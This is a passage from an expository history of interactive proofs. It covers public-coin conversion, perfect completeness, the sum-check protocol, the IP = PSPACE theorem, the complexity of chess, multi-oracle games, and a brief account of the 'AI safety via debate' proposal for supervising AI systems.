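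The checker now has to decide whether the set has 1,440 members or 720, without counting them. It randomly picks a rule h, which assigns one of 4,096 labels to every possible pair, and a target label y. The rule comes from a family in which the labels of any two different pairs are independent and uniformly random. The checker shows h and y to the oracle and asks for a set member that h labels y.

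If the set has only 720 members, the chance that any of them receives the target label is at most 720/4,096, or about 17.6 per cent. If it has 1,440, the chance is at least

1,440/4,096 − ½ × (1,440/4,096)² ≈ 29.0 per cent.

The subtracted term allows for cases in which several members receive the target label. In a thousand attempts, an honest oracle succeeds on average at least about 290 times, and a lying one at most about 176. The checker accepts if the number of successes reaches a threshold in between, such as 211. Enough attempts make both kinds of error arbitrarily unlikely.

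The oracle sees every random choice before it replies, but this does not help it cheat, because it must produce a real member of the set with the right label, and knowing the label does not add members to the set. For interactive proofs in general, Goldwasser and Sipser apply the same kind of test to the checker's hidden coin tosses. The oracle in effect proves that a large share of those tosses would have led the checker to accept.

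*On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* (2021) points out that the conversion can make the honest oracle's running time grow by more than any polynomial. This slowdown matters when a real computer has to produce the proof, though not when the oracle has unlimited computing power.

Public coins can also make a proof easier to pass on. Babai and Moran suggest that, for a protocol with only two messages, people could agree on a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, and use it as Arthur's tosses. Merlin's reply would then be worth keeping for later generations. This fails if Arthur has to toss again after Merlin replies, because a Merlin who knew the later tosses in advance could adapt his first reply to them.

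### Removing one kind of error

After the conversion to public coins, the checker occasionally rejects a true claim, because an honest oracle may by chance find too few members with the right labels. The original graph test did not have this flaw. The 1989 method of Furer and colleagues removes the error but adds one round.

Their construction starts from a public-coin protocol. Suppose its checker tosses 100 coins in total, and repetition has already reduced each kind of error to less than 1 in 300. In the new protocol, the oracle first sends 100 *masks*, each a string of 100 zeros and ones. The two parties then play 100 copies of the old protocol in parallel, one for each mask. The checker still tosses only 100 coins in total and uses the same tosses in every copy, but in each copy it reverses the tosses where that copy's mask has a one. It accepts if at least one copy ends in acceptance.

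Suppose the claim is true. Call a sequence of tosses bad if the honest oracle would fail on it in the old protocol. Fewer than 1 in 300 sequences are bad. If the oracle picked its masks at random, then for any particular sequence of tosses, the chance that all 100 masks turned it into a bad one would be less than (1/300)¹⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so the chance that the masks failed for any of them would be less than

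2¹⁰⁰ × (1/300)¹⁰⁰ = (1/150)¹⁰⁰.

Since this is far below 1, some choice of masks must work for *every* sequence of coin tosses the checker could get. An oracle with unlimited power can find such masks and send them, and the checker is then certain to accept.

Now suppose the claim is false. The oracle must choose its masks before the checker tosses the coins, and reversing some of the tosses in a random sequence gives another random sequence. A lying oracle therefore has less than a 1 in 300 chance of succeeding in any single copy, even if it bases its answers on what happens in the other copies. Its chance of succeeding in at least one of the hundred copies is less than 100/300, or 1/3, and repeating the new protocol makes that chance as small as the checker wants.

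Furer and colleagues observed that completeness is in a sense the oracle's responsibility, while soundness is the checker's. An oracle with unlimited power can do the extra work needed to ensure that a true claim never fails. Soundness cannot be made perfect in the same way. Furer and colleagues also proved that if the checker never accepts a false claim, the protocol can verify only claims in NP, even if the checker tosses coins and keeps them hidden.

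The proof extends the one for checkers without coins, in which the written conversation served as a certificate. When the checker tosses coins, its questions depend on the tosses as well as on the earlier answers, so the certificate has to include both. Let r be the sequence of tosses, q₁, …, qₖ the questions and a₁, …, aₖ the answers in some conversation that ends in acceptance. The certificate is

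r, q₁, a₁, q₂, a₂, …, qₖ, aₖ.

A checker tests it for a claim x by replaying the written conversation as in the earlier proof, using r in place of fresh coin tosses. The certificate is still short because a polynomial-time checker can toss only polynomially many coins.

If x is true, an honest oracle succeeds with positive probability, so the checker accepts on at least one sequence of coin tosses r. That sequence, with the questions and answers that go with it, is a certificate. Suppose x is false but also has a certificate. An oracle could memorise the answers in it and give them in a live interrogation. With probability 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the number of coins, the checker would toss the sequence r, ask the written questions, receive the written answers and accept a false claim. Perfect soundness rules this out, so no false claim has a certificate, and every claim that the protocol can verify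 belongs to NP.

The proof fails if the soundness error is even slightly above zero, as the graph test shows. For two isomorphic graphs, someone can write down fifty coin tosses, fifty renumberings and fifty correct replies, and this document passes every check. It records a conversation that could take place if the oracle were lucky. Adding rounds makes such luck rarer, but every sequence of tosses still has a matching list of replies.

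A checker that tosses ℓ coins has 2^ℓ equally likely sequences of tosses, so its soundness error, the chance that it accepts a false claim, is either zero or at least 2^(−ℓ). To get a lower positive error and still check claims outside NP, it has to toss more coins.

### How far a few rounds can reach

Graph non-isomorphism had an interactive proof before anyone knew a certificate for it, but it may well have certificates. AM is the class of claims that Arthur can check with two messages, his coin tosses followed by Merlin's reply. Babai proved that any larger fixed number of messages can be reduced to two, so AM contains every claim that can be checked in a fixed number of rounds. By Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem, this also holds when the coins are hidden, so graph non-isomorphism is in AM.

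Complexity theorists have since proved that AM equals NP under plausible but unproven assumptions. Roughly, the assumptions are that some problems solvable in exponential time require exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits can use certificates. A checker could then compute a list of polynomially many coin sequences to use instead of random tosses, and Merlin's replies to all of them would form a certificate. By Furer and colleagues' result, the protocol can be chosen so that Merlin has a good reply to every sequence if the claim is true. If the claim is false, the hardness assumption guarantees that he has no good reply to at least one sequence on the list.

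If these assumptions are correct, graph non-isomorphism is in NP, and randomness gives the checker a practical substitute for certificates that nobody yet knows how to use with certainty. In 2015 Babai announced an algorithm, which he corrected in 2017, that decides in *quasipolynomial* time whether two graphs with n points are isomorphic. The number of steps is at most 2 raised to a fixed power of log n, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than 2ⁿ. A record of the algorithm's run is a certificate of quasipolynomial length, and it doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

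Verifying that a formula has no solution would be more significant, because every coNP claim can be rewritten in that form. A fixed number of rounds is probably not enough for this. Ravi Boppana, Johan Håstad and Stathis Zachos showed that if it were, the *polynomial hierarchy* would collapse. Each level of this hierarchy allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for every" than the level below. At the first level, an NP claim has the form "there is a certificate that passes", and a coNP claim has the form "every candidate fails". The next level contains claims such as "there is an x such that for every y, the pair passes a given test", as well as claims that start with "for every" instead. Theorists generally believe that the hierarchy does not collapse, meaning that each level contains claims that the levels below do not.

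Babai and Moran show in a few lines that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if Arthur could check every coNP claim in a fixed number of rounds. To prove a claim of the form "there is an x such that for every y …", Merlin could send x and then prove the part that begins "for every y". The conversation would still have a fixed number of messages, so Babai's theorem would reduce it to two. By the 1989 result, it could also have perfect completeness. The claim would then be true exactly when *for every* sequence of tosses *there is* a reply that Arthur accepts. Every "there is … for every" claim could be rewritten this way as a "for every … there is" claim, and all the higher levels of the hierarchy would collapse to the second.

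The same argument gives strong evidence that graph isomorphism is not among the hardest problems in NP. If it were, every coNP claim could be rewritten as a claim that two graphs are not isomorphic, and Arthur could use the graph test to check any such claim with two messages.

This left open what a checker could verify if the number of rounds were allowed to grow with the length of the claim. Babai and Moran proved that halving the number of messages does not change what can be verified, as long as at least two remain, but repeated halving makes the messages too long to reduce a growing number of them to two. In 1988 they reported that every natural claim known to have a public-coin proof, with any number of messages, also had one with two. Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser had also constructed a black box such that, when the checker and its procedures can consult it, even long interrogations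 cannot verify every coNP claim.

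## The sum-check protocol and the reach of a single oracle, 1989 to 1992

Few theorists in the late 1980s expected long interrogations to check many more claims than certificates could. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, recall a general belief that no oracle could prove every coNP claim, such as the claim that a formula has no solution. Fortnow and Sipser's black box seemed to support this belief. Babai, in *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction* (1990), says he had found it plausible too, and describes how it was disproved within a month.

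On 27 November 1989 Noam Nisan told a few friends by email that several oracles, unable to communicate with one another, could prove the value of a *permanent*. If a square table of zeros and ones records which of n workers can do which of n jobs, its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Leslie Valiant had shown in 1979 that computing permanents is as hard as counting the solutions of formulas. In the summer of 1989 Seinosuke Toda had shown that a black box for such counts would let a program decide every claim in the polynomial hierarchy. A way to check permanents therefore gave a way to check the whole hierarchy, including coNP.

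Lance Fortnow kept asking whether one oracle might be enough. On 11 December he, Carsten Lund and Howard Karloff in Chicago turned Nisan's result into a protocol with a single oracle, and they and Nisan announced it by email two days later. Babai estimates that a dozen or more people then raced to extend the method to PSPACE. Adi Shamir was the first to announce that he had done it, on 26 December.

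Babai also tells the story as a fable. Arthur orders Merlin to seat 150 knights at the Round Table so that no neighbours fight. Merlin sees at once that no such seating exists, but he cannot prove it, and Arthur locks him in a cave. The email of 13 December reaches him centuries later. Merlin writes to Arthur that a certain matrix with more than 100 million rows has a permanent of zero exactly when no such seating exists, and offers to convince him of this with an error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

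### Merging two doubtful claims

Suppose an oracle misstates how many solutions a formula has. The checker could ask how many solutions make the first variable false and how many make it true, and confirm that the two answers add up to the stated total. If they do, at least one of them is wrong, but the checker does not know which. If it follows up on both, the number of claims doubles with every variable. If it follows up on one at random, the oracle can give one correct answer and one false one each time. The checker then catches the error only if it picks the false answer for all n variables, which happens with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

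Lund and colleagues merged the two doubtful claims into one that is almost certainly false if either original claim is false. In the original claims, the oracle states the permanents of two matrices, C and D. The permanent of the matrix C + x(D − C) is a polynomial in x that equals the permanent of C when x is 0 and that of D when x is 1. The checker asks the oracle for this polynomial, confirms that it gives the stated values at 0 and 1, and picks a random x. It then needs to check only the permanent of the matrix for that x.

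Babai and Fortnow, and separately Shamir, soon showed how to apply the idea directly to formulas, without permanents. Textbooks now teach their version as the *sum-check protocol*.

### From logic to polynomials

The first step, *arithmetisation*, turns a formula into a polynomial. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and translate as follows:

- "not A" becomes 1 − A;
- "A and B" becomes A × B;
- "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), which equals A + B − AB.

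The formula "x₁ or x₂" becomes

P(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂.

P gives 0, 1, 1 and 1 for the four combinations of zeros and ones, as the formula does. Adding these values gives the number of solutions, which is three.

Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has values when the variables are neither 0 nor 1. The checker works in a *finite field*, here the whole numbers from 0 to 100 with arithmetic modulo the prime 101. In this field P(40, 7) = 40 + 7 − 280 = −233, which leaves remainder 70. The inputs 40 and 7 don't correspond to truth values, but an oracle that lies about the count will also have to lie about values like P(40, 7).

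This works because two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points. The degree of a polynomial in one variable is the highest power of that variable. If a nonzero polynomial is zero at a point r, then x − r divides it, leaving a polynomial of degree one lower. Any other zero must be a zero of this remaining polynomial, because in a field a product is zero only if one of its factors is. A nonzero polynomial of degree d therefore has at most d zeros. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree only where their difference is zero, so they agree at no more than d points.

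The argument needs a prime modulus. Modulo 8, the polynomial x² − 1 has degree 2 but four zeros, at 1, 3, 5 and 7.

The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* extends the bound to several variables. Let P be a nonzero polynomial whose terms each have total degree at most d, and choose r₁, …, rₙ independently and at random from a field with q members. Then

Pr[P(r₁, …, rₙ) = 0] ≤ d/q.

To prove the bound, assume it holds for n − 1 variables. Let k be the highest power of x₁ in P, and let C be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies x₁ᵏ. C has degree at most d − k, so it is zero at the random point with probability at most (d − k)/q. If C is not zero there, P with the other values filled in is a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone, and a random r₁ makes it zero with probability at most k/q. The two bounds add up to d/q.

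For example, the polynomial x₁x₂ has degree 2. Modulo 101, it is zero at 201 of the 10,201 points, or 1.97 per cent, which is just below the bound of 2/101, or 1.98 per cent.

### Sum-check on a small example

Suppose an honest oracle claims that "x₁ or x₂" has three solutions. The checker asks it to add up P over both values of x₂ while leaving x₁ as an unknown X. The oracle replies

P(X, 0) + P(X, 1) = X + 1.

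Setting X to 0 and then to 1 gives 1 and 2, which add up to 3 as they should. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 40, and substitutes it for x₁. The oracle's polynomial gives 41, so the remaining claim is that P(40, 0) + P(40, 1) = 41.

In the second round the oracle sends P(40, X) = 40 − 39X. Its values at 0 and 1 are 40 and 1, which sum to 41. The checker picks another random number, say 7, for x₂. At 7 the oracle's polynomial gives 40 − 273, which leaves remainder 70. The checker computes P(40, 7) itself, also gets 70, and accepts.

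Now suppose the oracle claims that there are four solutions. It cannot send the true polynomial, X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 would add up to 3. It might instead send 2X + 1, whose values 1 and 3 add up to 4. The two polynomials agree only at X = 0. When the checker picks 40, the oracle has to defend the value 81, although the true value is 41.

The oracle has to lie again in the second round. It might send 40 + X, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 81. The true polynomial is 40 − 39X, and the two agree only at X = 0. When the checker picks 7, the oracle's polynomial gives 47, but the checker computes P(40, 7) = 70 and rejects.

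The oracle can get the false count accepted only if the checker happens to pick a number that favours it. If the checker had picked 0 in the first round, both polynomials would have given 1, the remaining claim would have been true, and the oracle could have answered honestly from then on. The chance of picking 0 is 1 in 101. The second round gives the oracle another chance of the same size, so the soundness error is at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

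The checker must reject any polynomial whose degree is above a set limit, which is 1 in this example. Otherwise the oracle could send X + 2 − X¹⁰⁰. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, yet it agrees with X + 1 at all 100 nonzero points, because the hundredth power of any nonzero number leaves remainder 1 modulo 101. The checker must also keep each random number secret until the oracle has sent that round's polynomial. An oracle that knew the number would be 40 could send 24X + 91, which passes the test for four solutions and gives the true value 41 at X = 40.

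### The general protocol and its error

Let P be a polynomial with n variables, of degree at most d in each, over a field with q members. The oracle claims that the values of P at all 2ⁿ combinations of zeros and ones add up to S. Following the description by Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, each of the n rounds has three steps:

1. The oracle sends a polynomial g in one variable. An honest oracle fills in the random numbers chosen so far, leaves the next variable open, and adds up P over zeros and ones for all the later variables.
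2. The checker rejects unless g has degree at most d and g(0) + g(1) equals the current claim, which is S in the first round.
3. The checker sends a random member r of the field, and g(r) becomes the new claim.

After the last round, the checker evaluates P at the n random numbers and accepts if the result equals the final claim, as it always does when the oracle is honest.

If S is wrong, the lying oracle starts with a false claim. In any round that begins with one, the honest polynomial would fail the test in step 2, so the oracle has to send a different one. The two agree at no more than d points, so the new claim is true with probability at most d/q. If this never happens, the last claim is a false value of P at a single point, and the checker is certain to notice. Over n rounds the chances add up to at most

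soundness error ≤ n × d/q,

that is, the number of variables times the degree, divided by the size of the field.

The checker can make the chance of error as small as needed by using a larger prime. For a formula with 100 variables, each occurring at most 1,000 times, the degree d is at most 1,000, so n × d is at most 100,000. A 36-digit prime slightly above 2¹¹⁷ then makes the chance of error less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The oracle sends at most 1,001 coefficients in each of 100 rounds, about 1.5 megabytes in total, and the checker becomes confident of a sum with more than 10³⁰ terms. In the original protocol, the oracle also supplies the prime, with Pratt's certificate that it is prime, so the checker need not find one.

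### Proving that a formula has no solution

A formula has no solution exactly when the sum is zero. The prime must be larger than 2ⁿ, so that a positive number of solutions can't leave remainder zero.

The formula G from the discussion of certificates shows how this works. It has three variables and five brackets,

G = (x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z) and (not x or y) and (x or z),

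and no solution. Leaving x open and adding up the polynomial for G over the four values of y and z gives the honest first message,

X⁴ − 2X³ − X² + 2X.

This is zero at X = 0 and at X = 1, so it passes the test for a claimed sum of zero. It need not be zero at other points. At X = 5 it is 360, which is 57 modulo 101. The oracle then has to justify the value 57, as it justified 41 before. The degrees in x, y and z are 4, 3 and 3, so the error is at most 10/101. With the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the bound would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

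Trying all eight combinations is easier for a formula this small. With 100 variables, the checker asks 100 questions instead of trying about 10³⁰ combinations. Every coNP claim can be rewritten as a claim that some formula has no solution, so the salesman can now also check that no round trip is shorter than 940 kilometres, which he previously had to take on trust.

The number of rounds grows with the number of variables. Lund and colleagues note that it can be cut by any constant factor, but a theorem of Boppana, Håstad and Zachos implies that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if a fixed number of rounds were enough. Babai calls their protocol the first in the literature that seems to need an unlimited number of rounds.

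### Alternating "for every" and "there is"

Counting the solutions of formulas does not obviously settle every PSPACE claim. For that, Shamir used *quantified formulas*, in which each variable comes with "for every" or "there is". An example is

for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y).

The part in brackets is true when x and y differ, so the whole statement is true. If "there is a y" came first, it would be false, because no single y differs from both values of x.

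Every PSPACE claim can be rewritten as a quantified formula of polynomial length. *IP = PSPACE* (Mittmann, 2006) explains the proof, which Stockmeyer and Meyer found in 1973. A program with m bits of memory reaches its answer within 2ᵐ steps or not at all. State A leads to state B within 2ⁱ⁺¹ steps exactly when there is a midpoint Z such that A leads to Z and Z leads to B, each within 2ⁱ steps. The formula combines both halves into one condition: for every pair of states that is either (A, Z) or (Z, B), the first leads to the second within 2ⁱ steps. The 2ⁱ-step statement therefore appears only once, whereas writing out both halves would double the formula's length each time. Repeating this m times covers the whole run.

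To arithmetise the quantifiers, treat "for every x" as an "and" of the two cases x = 0 and x = 1, and "there is an x" as an "or":

- "for every x" turns P into P(0) × P(1);
- "there is an x" turns P into 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)).

The whole formula has value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The oracle could try to remove the quantifiers one at a time, as it removed sums before, but each quantifier multiplies two copies of the polynomial together, which can double the degree in all the variables quantified further out. With a hundred quantifiers, the first message might have around 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients, too many for the checker to read.

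Shamir avoided this by renaming variables. At each "for every", his construction introduces a new variable, requires it to equal the old one, and uses it from then on. No variable then goes through more than a few doublings, and according to Babai the new formula's length is at most the square of the old one's.

Alexander Shen found a simpler method, which Katz (2011), in *Notes on Complexity Theory*, presents in detail. For x = 0 and x = 1, every power of x equals x itself. Lowering all the powers to 1 therefore changes nothing at the points that matter to the formula. For instance, x₁⁵x₂⁴ + x₁⁶ + x₁⁷x₂ becomes 2x₁x₂ + x₁. Written as an operation on P, the reduction in x gives

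(1 − x) × P(0) + x × P(1).

The reduced polynomial usually differs from the original at points other than 0 and 1, so the oracle also has to prove in an extra round that each reduction is correct. The checker starts with a claimed value for the reduced polynomial at a random point r. The oracle sends the unreduced polynomial g, and the checker tests whether (1 − r) × g(0) + r × g(1) equals that value. The checker then picks a new random number for the same variable and continues with g.

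For the statement about x and y, the brackets become P = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy). "There is a y" turns this into 1 − x + x², which reduces to the constant 1. An honest oracle would get through the rounds like this:

| Operation removed | Oracle's message | Checker's test | Random choice | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "for every x" | 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | x = 3 | 1 |
| reduction in x | 1 − X + X² | (1 − 3) × 1 + 3 × 1 = 1 | x = 5 | 21 |
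| "there is a y" | 5 − 29Y + 20Y² | 1 − (1 − 5)(1 + 4) = 21 | y = 2 | 27 |

Finally the checker computes P(5, 2) = (−3) × (−9) = 27 and accepts.

In Katz's general version, every quantifier comes with a reduction of each variable still in use, which keeps most messages to degree 2 at most. The protocol also reduces the polynomial for the brackets before the quantifiers apply to it, and the oracle proves these reductions last. With n variables and m brackets of three terms each, they take up the final n rounds, in which the messages can have degree up to 3m. Over the whole protocol, the chances of a lucky escape add up to

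soundness error ≤ (3mn + n²)/q.

For 100 variables and 400 brackets the protocol takes 5,150 rounds, and a prime slightly above 2¹¹⁷ again brings the error below 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

Shamir's original proof translated "or" and "there is" as plain addition, so a true formula could have any positive value. Mittmann gives a true formula with k variables whose value is 2 to the power of 2ᵏ⁻¹, a number far too long to send. The oracle therefore chooses a prime that does not divide the value and works with remainders. Choosing the prime dishonestly does not help the oracle, because a false formula has value zero, which leaves remainder zero modulo every prime.

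The 1990 conference version, *IP=PSPACE (interactive proof=polynomial space)*, points out that the protocol's checker can toss all its coins in public and that an honest oracle succeeds with probability one. Goldwasser and Sipser, and Furer and colleagues, had needed separate constructions to achieve these two properties.

### Why one oracle reaches no further

Shamir (1992) proves in *IP = PSPACE* that the claims a checker can verify by random questioning are exactly those in PSPACE. The easier half of the theorem, which sets the upper limit, follows from work by Christos Papadimitriou in 1983.

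Take any interactive proof and any claim x. A program with polynomial memory can calculate the highest probability with which any oracle could get x accepted. It considers the tree of all possible conversations, in which each branch adds one message, and gives every point in the tree a value, working back from the end:

- a finished conversation has value 1 if the checker accepts and 0 if it rejects;
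- where the oracle speaks next, the value is the *maximum* over its possible messages;
- where the checker speaks next, the value is the *average* over its possible messages, weighted by their probabilities.

The value at the start of the conversation is the success rate of the best possible oracle. This value is at least 2/3 if x is true and at most 1/3 if x is false, so the program can use it to determine whether x is true.

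When the checker hides its coins, the program in the slides *Interactive proofs* computes its weights from only the coin sequences that fit the conversation so far. Without this restriction, the program might calculate as if the oracle knew a coin it never saw. In the graph test with two isomorphic graphs, half the coin sequences that could have produced H came from each graph. The replies "1" and "2" are therefore each right half the time, and the maximum of the two probabilities is 1/2.

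The program explores the enormous tree one branch at a time. It stores only the messages on that branch and a running maximum or average at each level, and it reuses the memory when it moves on. Polynomial memory is enough because a checker that runs in polynomial time exchanges only polynomially many messages of polynomial length. The probabilities fit too, because they are fractions and the number of coin tosses limits the size of their denominators.

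The same calculation finds the oracle's best message at every point. An oracle with polynomial memory and enough time can therefore do as well as one with unlimited power, whether it is honest or lying. Paul Feldman had observed this in 1986.

The theorem also removes the asymmetry between "yes" and "no" answers that certificates have. The negation of a PSPACE claim is also a PSPACE claim, so an honest oracle can convince the checker of whichever is true.

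### The chessmaster's claim

"White can force a win" means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until mate. This is a quantified formula. Its variables spell out the moves in zeros and ones, and the part in brackets states that White plays legally and gives mate unless Black breaks the rules first. The crowd can check the claim without playing any chess, by asking about polynomials in which one digit of a move may be 57 instead of 0 or 1.

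The formula has polynomial length only if the number of moves has a polynomial limit. Theorists have worked out the complexity of chess on an n by n board under different move limits. *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) credits James Storer (1983) with the result for polynomial limits and Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein (1981) with the result for unlimited play. *Complexity of Retrograde and Helpmate Chess Problems* (2020) adds the two remaining cases.

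| Limit on White's moves | Difficulty of deciding whether White can force a win |
|---|---|
| a fixed number | in P |
| polynomial in the size of the board | PSPACE-complete |
| exponential, or none | EXPTIME-complete |

A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every claim in the class can be rewritten as a case of it. EXPTIME is another name for EXP.

The chessmaster can therefore prove his claim to the crowd if the rules limit games to a polynomial number of moves. A generalised fifty-move rule would do this. Any game has only polynomially many captures and pawn moves, so if a game is drawn after a polynomial number of moves without either, its total length is polynomial. Without a limit, one oracle could prove every forced win only if EXP were equal to PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out but few theorists expect. Two oracles that cannot communicate could prove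 every forced win whether or not the two classes are equal, because EXP is contained in NEXP.

None of this classifies chess on the ordinary board, where the claim about the opening position is a single statement with a fixed answer. The crowd can still use the protocol on that statement, because a limit on the number of moves makes it a finite formula. The amount of work depends on the formula's length.

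The nerd in the story argued from the number of possible games. Fraenkel (2006) shows that a large number of possible games does not make a game hard. Nim, in which players take objects from heaps, can have more possible moves than chess at moderate sizes, yet it has a very easy winning strategy. The EXPTIME result is better evidence of difficulty. Since P is smaller than EXP, no polynomial-time procedure can play unlimited n by n chess perfectly. Nobody has proved this for games with a polynomial limit.

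Aaronson's original story involves a single position. The reader who pointed out that a mortal might have found a clever strategy for the opening position also suggested a better test of the man's powers. The crowd could choose a PSPACE-complete game, draw positions at random from a suitable distribution, and have him prove which side wins each one. By a theorem of Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow, anyone who could solve most of these positions could be used to solve every position in the game, so a trick that worked only for the opening would not help him.

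### What the honest oracle has to compute

The checker's work is modest, but the honest oracle must do far more. To compute its first message for a formula with 100 variables, the oracle adds up 2⁹⁹ cases, which would take about 20 trillion years at a billion cases a second. Later protocols greatly reduced the honest oracle's work for more limited kinds of claim.

Even an oracle that knows a formula has no solution must calculate sums like the one that gave 57 for G to prove it, and in general this is as hard as counting solutions. Lund and colleagues asked whether an oracle that can only tell which formulas have solutions could prove that one has none. Babai also listed as an open question whether any oracle with powers inside the polynomial hierarchy could do so.

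An oracle that can compute permanents can answer every question in the original protocol by computing more of them. The protocol can therefore be used to check a computer program that supposedly computes permanents. The checker uses the program as the oracle, running it on other matrices to get the coefficients of a polynomial. Lund and colleagues prove that the checker can then conclude, with high confidence, either that the program's answer for a given matrix is correct or that the program makes a mistake on some matrix. They say that earlier work on testing programs in this way inspired their protocol.

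Furer and colleagues proved that a checker with perfect soundness can verify only NP claims. So unless NP equals PSPACE, neither a stronger oracle nor a larger field can bring the soundness error to zero for every PSPACE claim. For example, the checker accepts the false claim that "x₁ or x₂" has four solutions if the oracle sends 2X + 1, the checker draws the random number 0, and the oracle answers honestly from then on. A larger field makes this less likely. Aaronson says that the chessmaster would need longer than the age of the universe to prove his claim in a lecture without questions, but adds that this is only a conjecture.

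## Questioning more than one oracle, 1988 to 2020

A checker with a single oracle must rely on its own random choices to catch every lie, and outside NP it can never do this with certainty. A second oracle can sometimes catch the lies instead. Whether any risk of error remains, and how much more the checker can verify, depends on what it can assume about the two oracles, which may be opponents or accomplices that cannot communicate with each other.

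### Two oracles that disagree

*The Noisy Oracle Problem* (Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz, 1990), first presented in 1988, compares the checker to a judge with little time who hears two lawyers. Both lawyers know the case thoroughly. One wants the judge to learn the facts and the other wants to hide them, but the judge does not know which is which.

Nobody knows how to certify in general that a formula has no solution, but the checker can establish this if at least one oracle is honest. It asks every oracle for a solution and tests each answer. If none works, the formula has no solution, because an honest oracle would have sent one.

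For PSPACE claims, the checker makes the oracles play a game. Take again the quantified formula

for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y).

Alice says the formula is true and Bob says it is false. Bob is claiming that some x has no suitable y, so he must name such an x. If he makes x true, Alice answers by making y false. The checker substitutes the two values, finds that both brackets are true, and decides for Alice. With the quantifiers in the other order, Alice would have to choose first, and Bob would win by copying her value.

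The possible plays form a tree. With 100 variables it has more than 10³⁰ end points, but the checker follows a single path and evaluates only the position at the end. One path is enough because an honest oracle on the correct side wins whatever the liar does. If the formula is true, Alice can pick each of her values so that what remains is still true, and nothing Bob picks can make it false. If the formula is false, Bob can keep it false in the same way.

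The crowd could settle the chessmaster's claim this way if it found an equally strong player who denied it. The two would play one game, and the crowd would only need to know the rules.

Feige and colleagues proved that a checker without coins can decide every PSPACE claim, at a time when theorists doubted that a single oracle could prove even every coNP claim. Their method also works with more than two oracles, even if only one is honest. The checker picks two oracles that disagree, has them play against each other, and dismisses the loser, who must be a liar. With n oracles, this takes at most n − 1 games.

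Checking is harder if the checker cannot tell which oracle sent which message. A liar can then back the correct side and discredit it with bad moves, and if the checker followed every suggested move, the number of games would grow exponentially. The solution is to play on a table of positions. Each oracle picks a column and makes a move in every position in it, and these lists of moves become the rows of the next table. An honest oracle picks a column in which the side to move can win from every position, and plays the winning moves. Every column of the next table then contains one position from the honest oracle's row, so whichever columns the oracles pick next, the table after that has another column of winning positions for the honest oracle. With n oracles, the table never has more than n rows and n columns.

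The paper takes its title from a related problem, in which the only oracle is honest but an enemy corrupts most of its messages. The checker asks each question many times and treats the replies as coming from many anonymous oracles. If one message in ten gets through intact, independently of the others, the chance that none of a thousand does is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The checker still tosses no coins, but its conclusion is now overwhelmingly probable rather than certain, because every message might be corrupted.

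Private coins give the checker no extra power when the oracles broadcast their messages and the liar hears the honest message before choosing its own. A program with polynomial memory can search the tree of conversations as it did for one oracle, taking a maximum where one side speaks, a minimum where the other does, and a sum over the checker's possible messages. If the honest oracle spoke last instead, it could choose its bit so that the sum of the two bits gave the right answer, and the checker could learn the truth of any claim.

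Feige and colleagues left open whether private coins help when neither oracle hears the other. Feige and Joe Kilian later showed that the checker can decide every claim in EXP in this setting, including claims about who wins n by n chess with no limit on moves.

The game method is certain only if at least one of the two oracles is honest. If both say that White can force a win, the checker stops and believes them, and two liars could agree to say so. The method therefore does not contradict the theorem that perfect soundness limits a checker to NP, because that theorem applies only to checkers that no oracle can fool, including a team of liars. The record of a finished game is not a certificate, since one liar could have written both sides' moves.

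### Debate

The same idea reappears in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes supervising AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge. Its theorem replaces the human with a polynomial-time procedure and states that, for every PSPACE problem, there is such a judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. In the short proof, Alice and Bob take turns choosing values for the variables of a quantified formula, and the judge evaluates the result. A debate of one statement can solve problems in NP, a debate with any fixed number of statements can solve those at a fixed level of the polynomial hierarchy, and a debate whose number of statements grows polynomially can solve those in PSPACE.

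One of their examples is counting primes. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her figures for the two halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 14 to 15 |
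| 14 to 15 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 15 |

The judge checks that the figures add up, tests whether 15 is prime, and finds that Alice lied. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰ the debate takes 100 rounds. The sum-check protocol had to merge two doubtful figures at random, but here Bob knows which one is wrong and has an incentive to say so. If Alice told the truth from the start, Bob will lose when the judge tests the last number, whichever halves he disputes.

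Irving and colleagues assume that each debater tries to win and plays perfectly, not that either is honest by nature. When play is imperfect, a debater who is right can lose by overlooking the decisive reply. Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy, and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

### Oracles in separate rooms

In 1988, Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson brought into complexity theory the idea of questioning several oracles separately, as police question suspects, so that they cannot adjust their answers to each other. The oracles may all be lying and may have agreed on a plan beforehand, but during the questioning each receives only the checker's messages.

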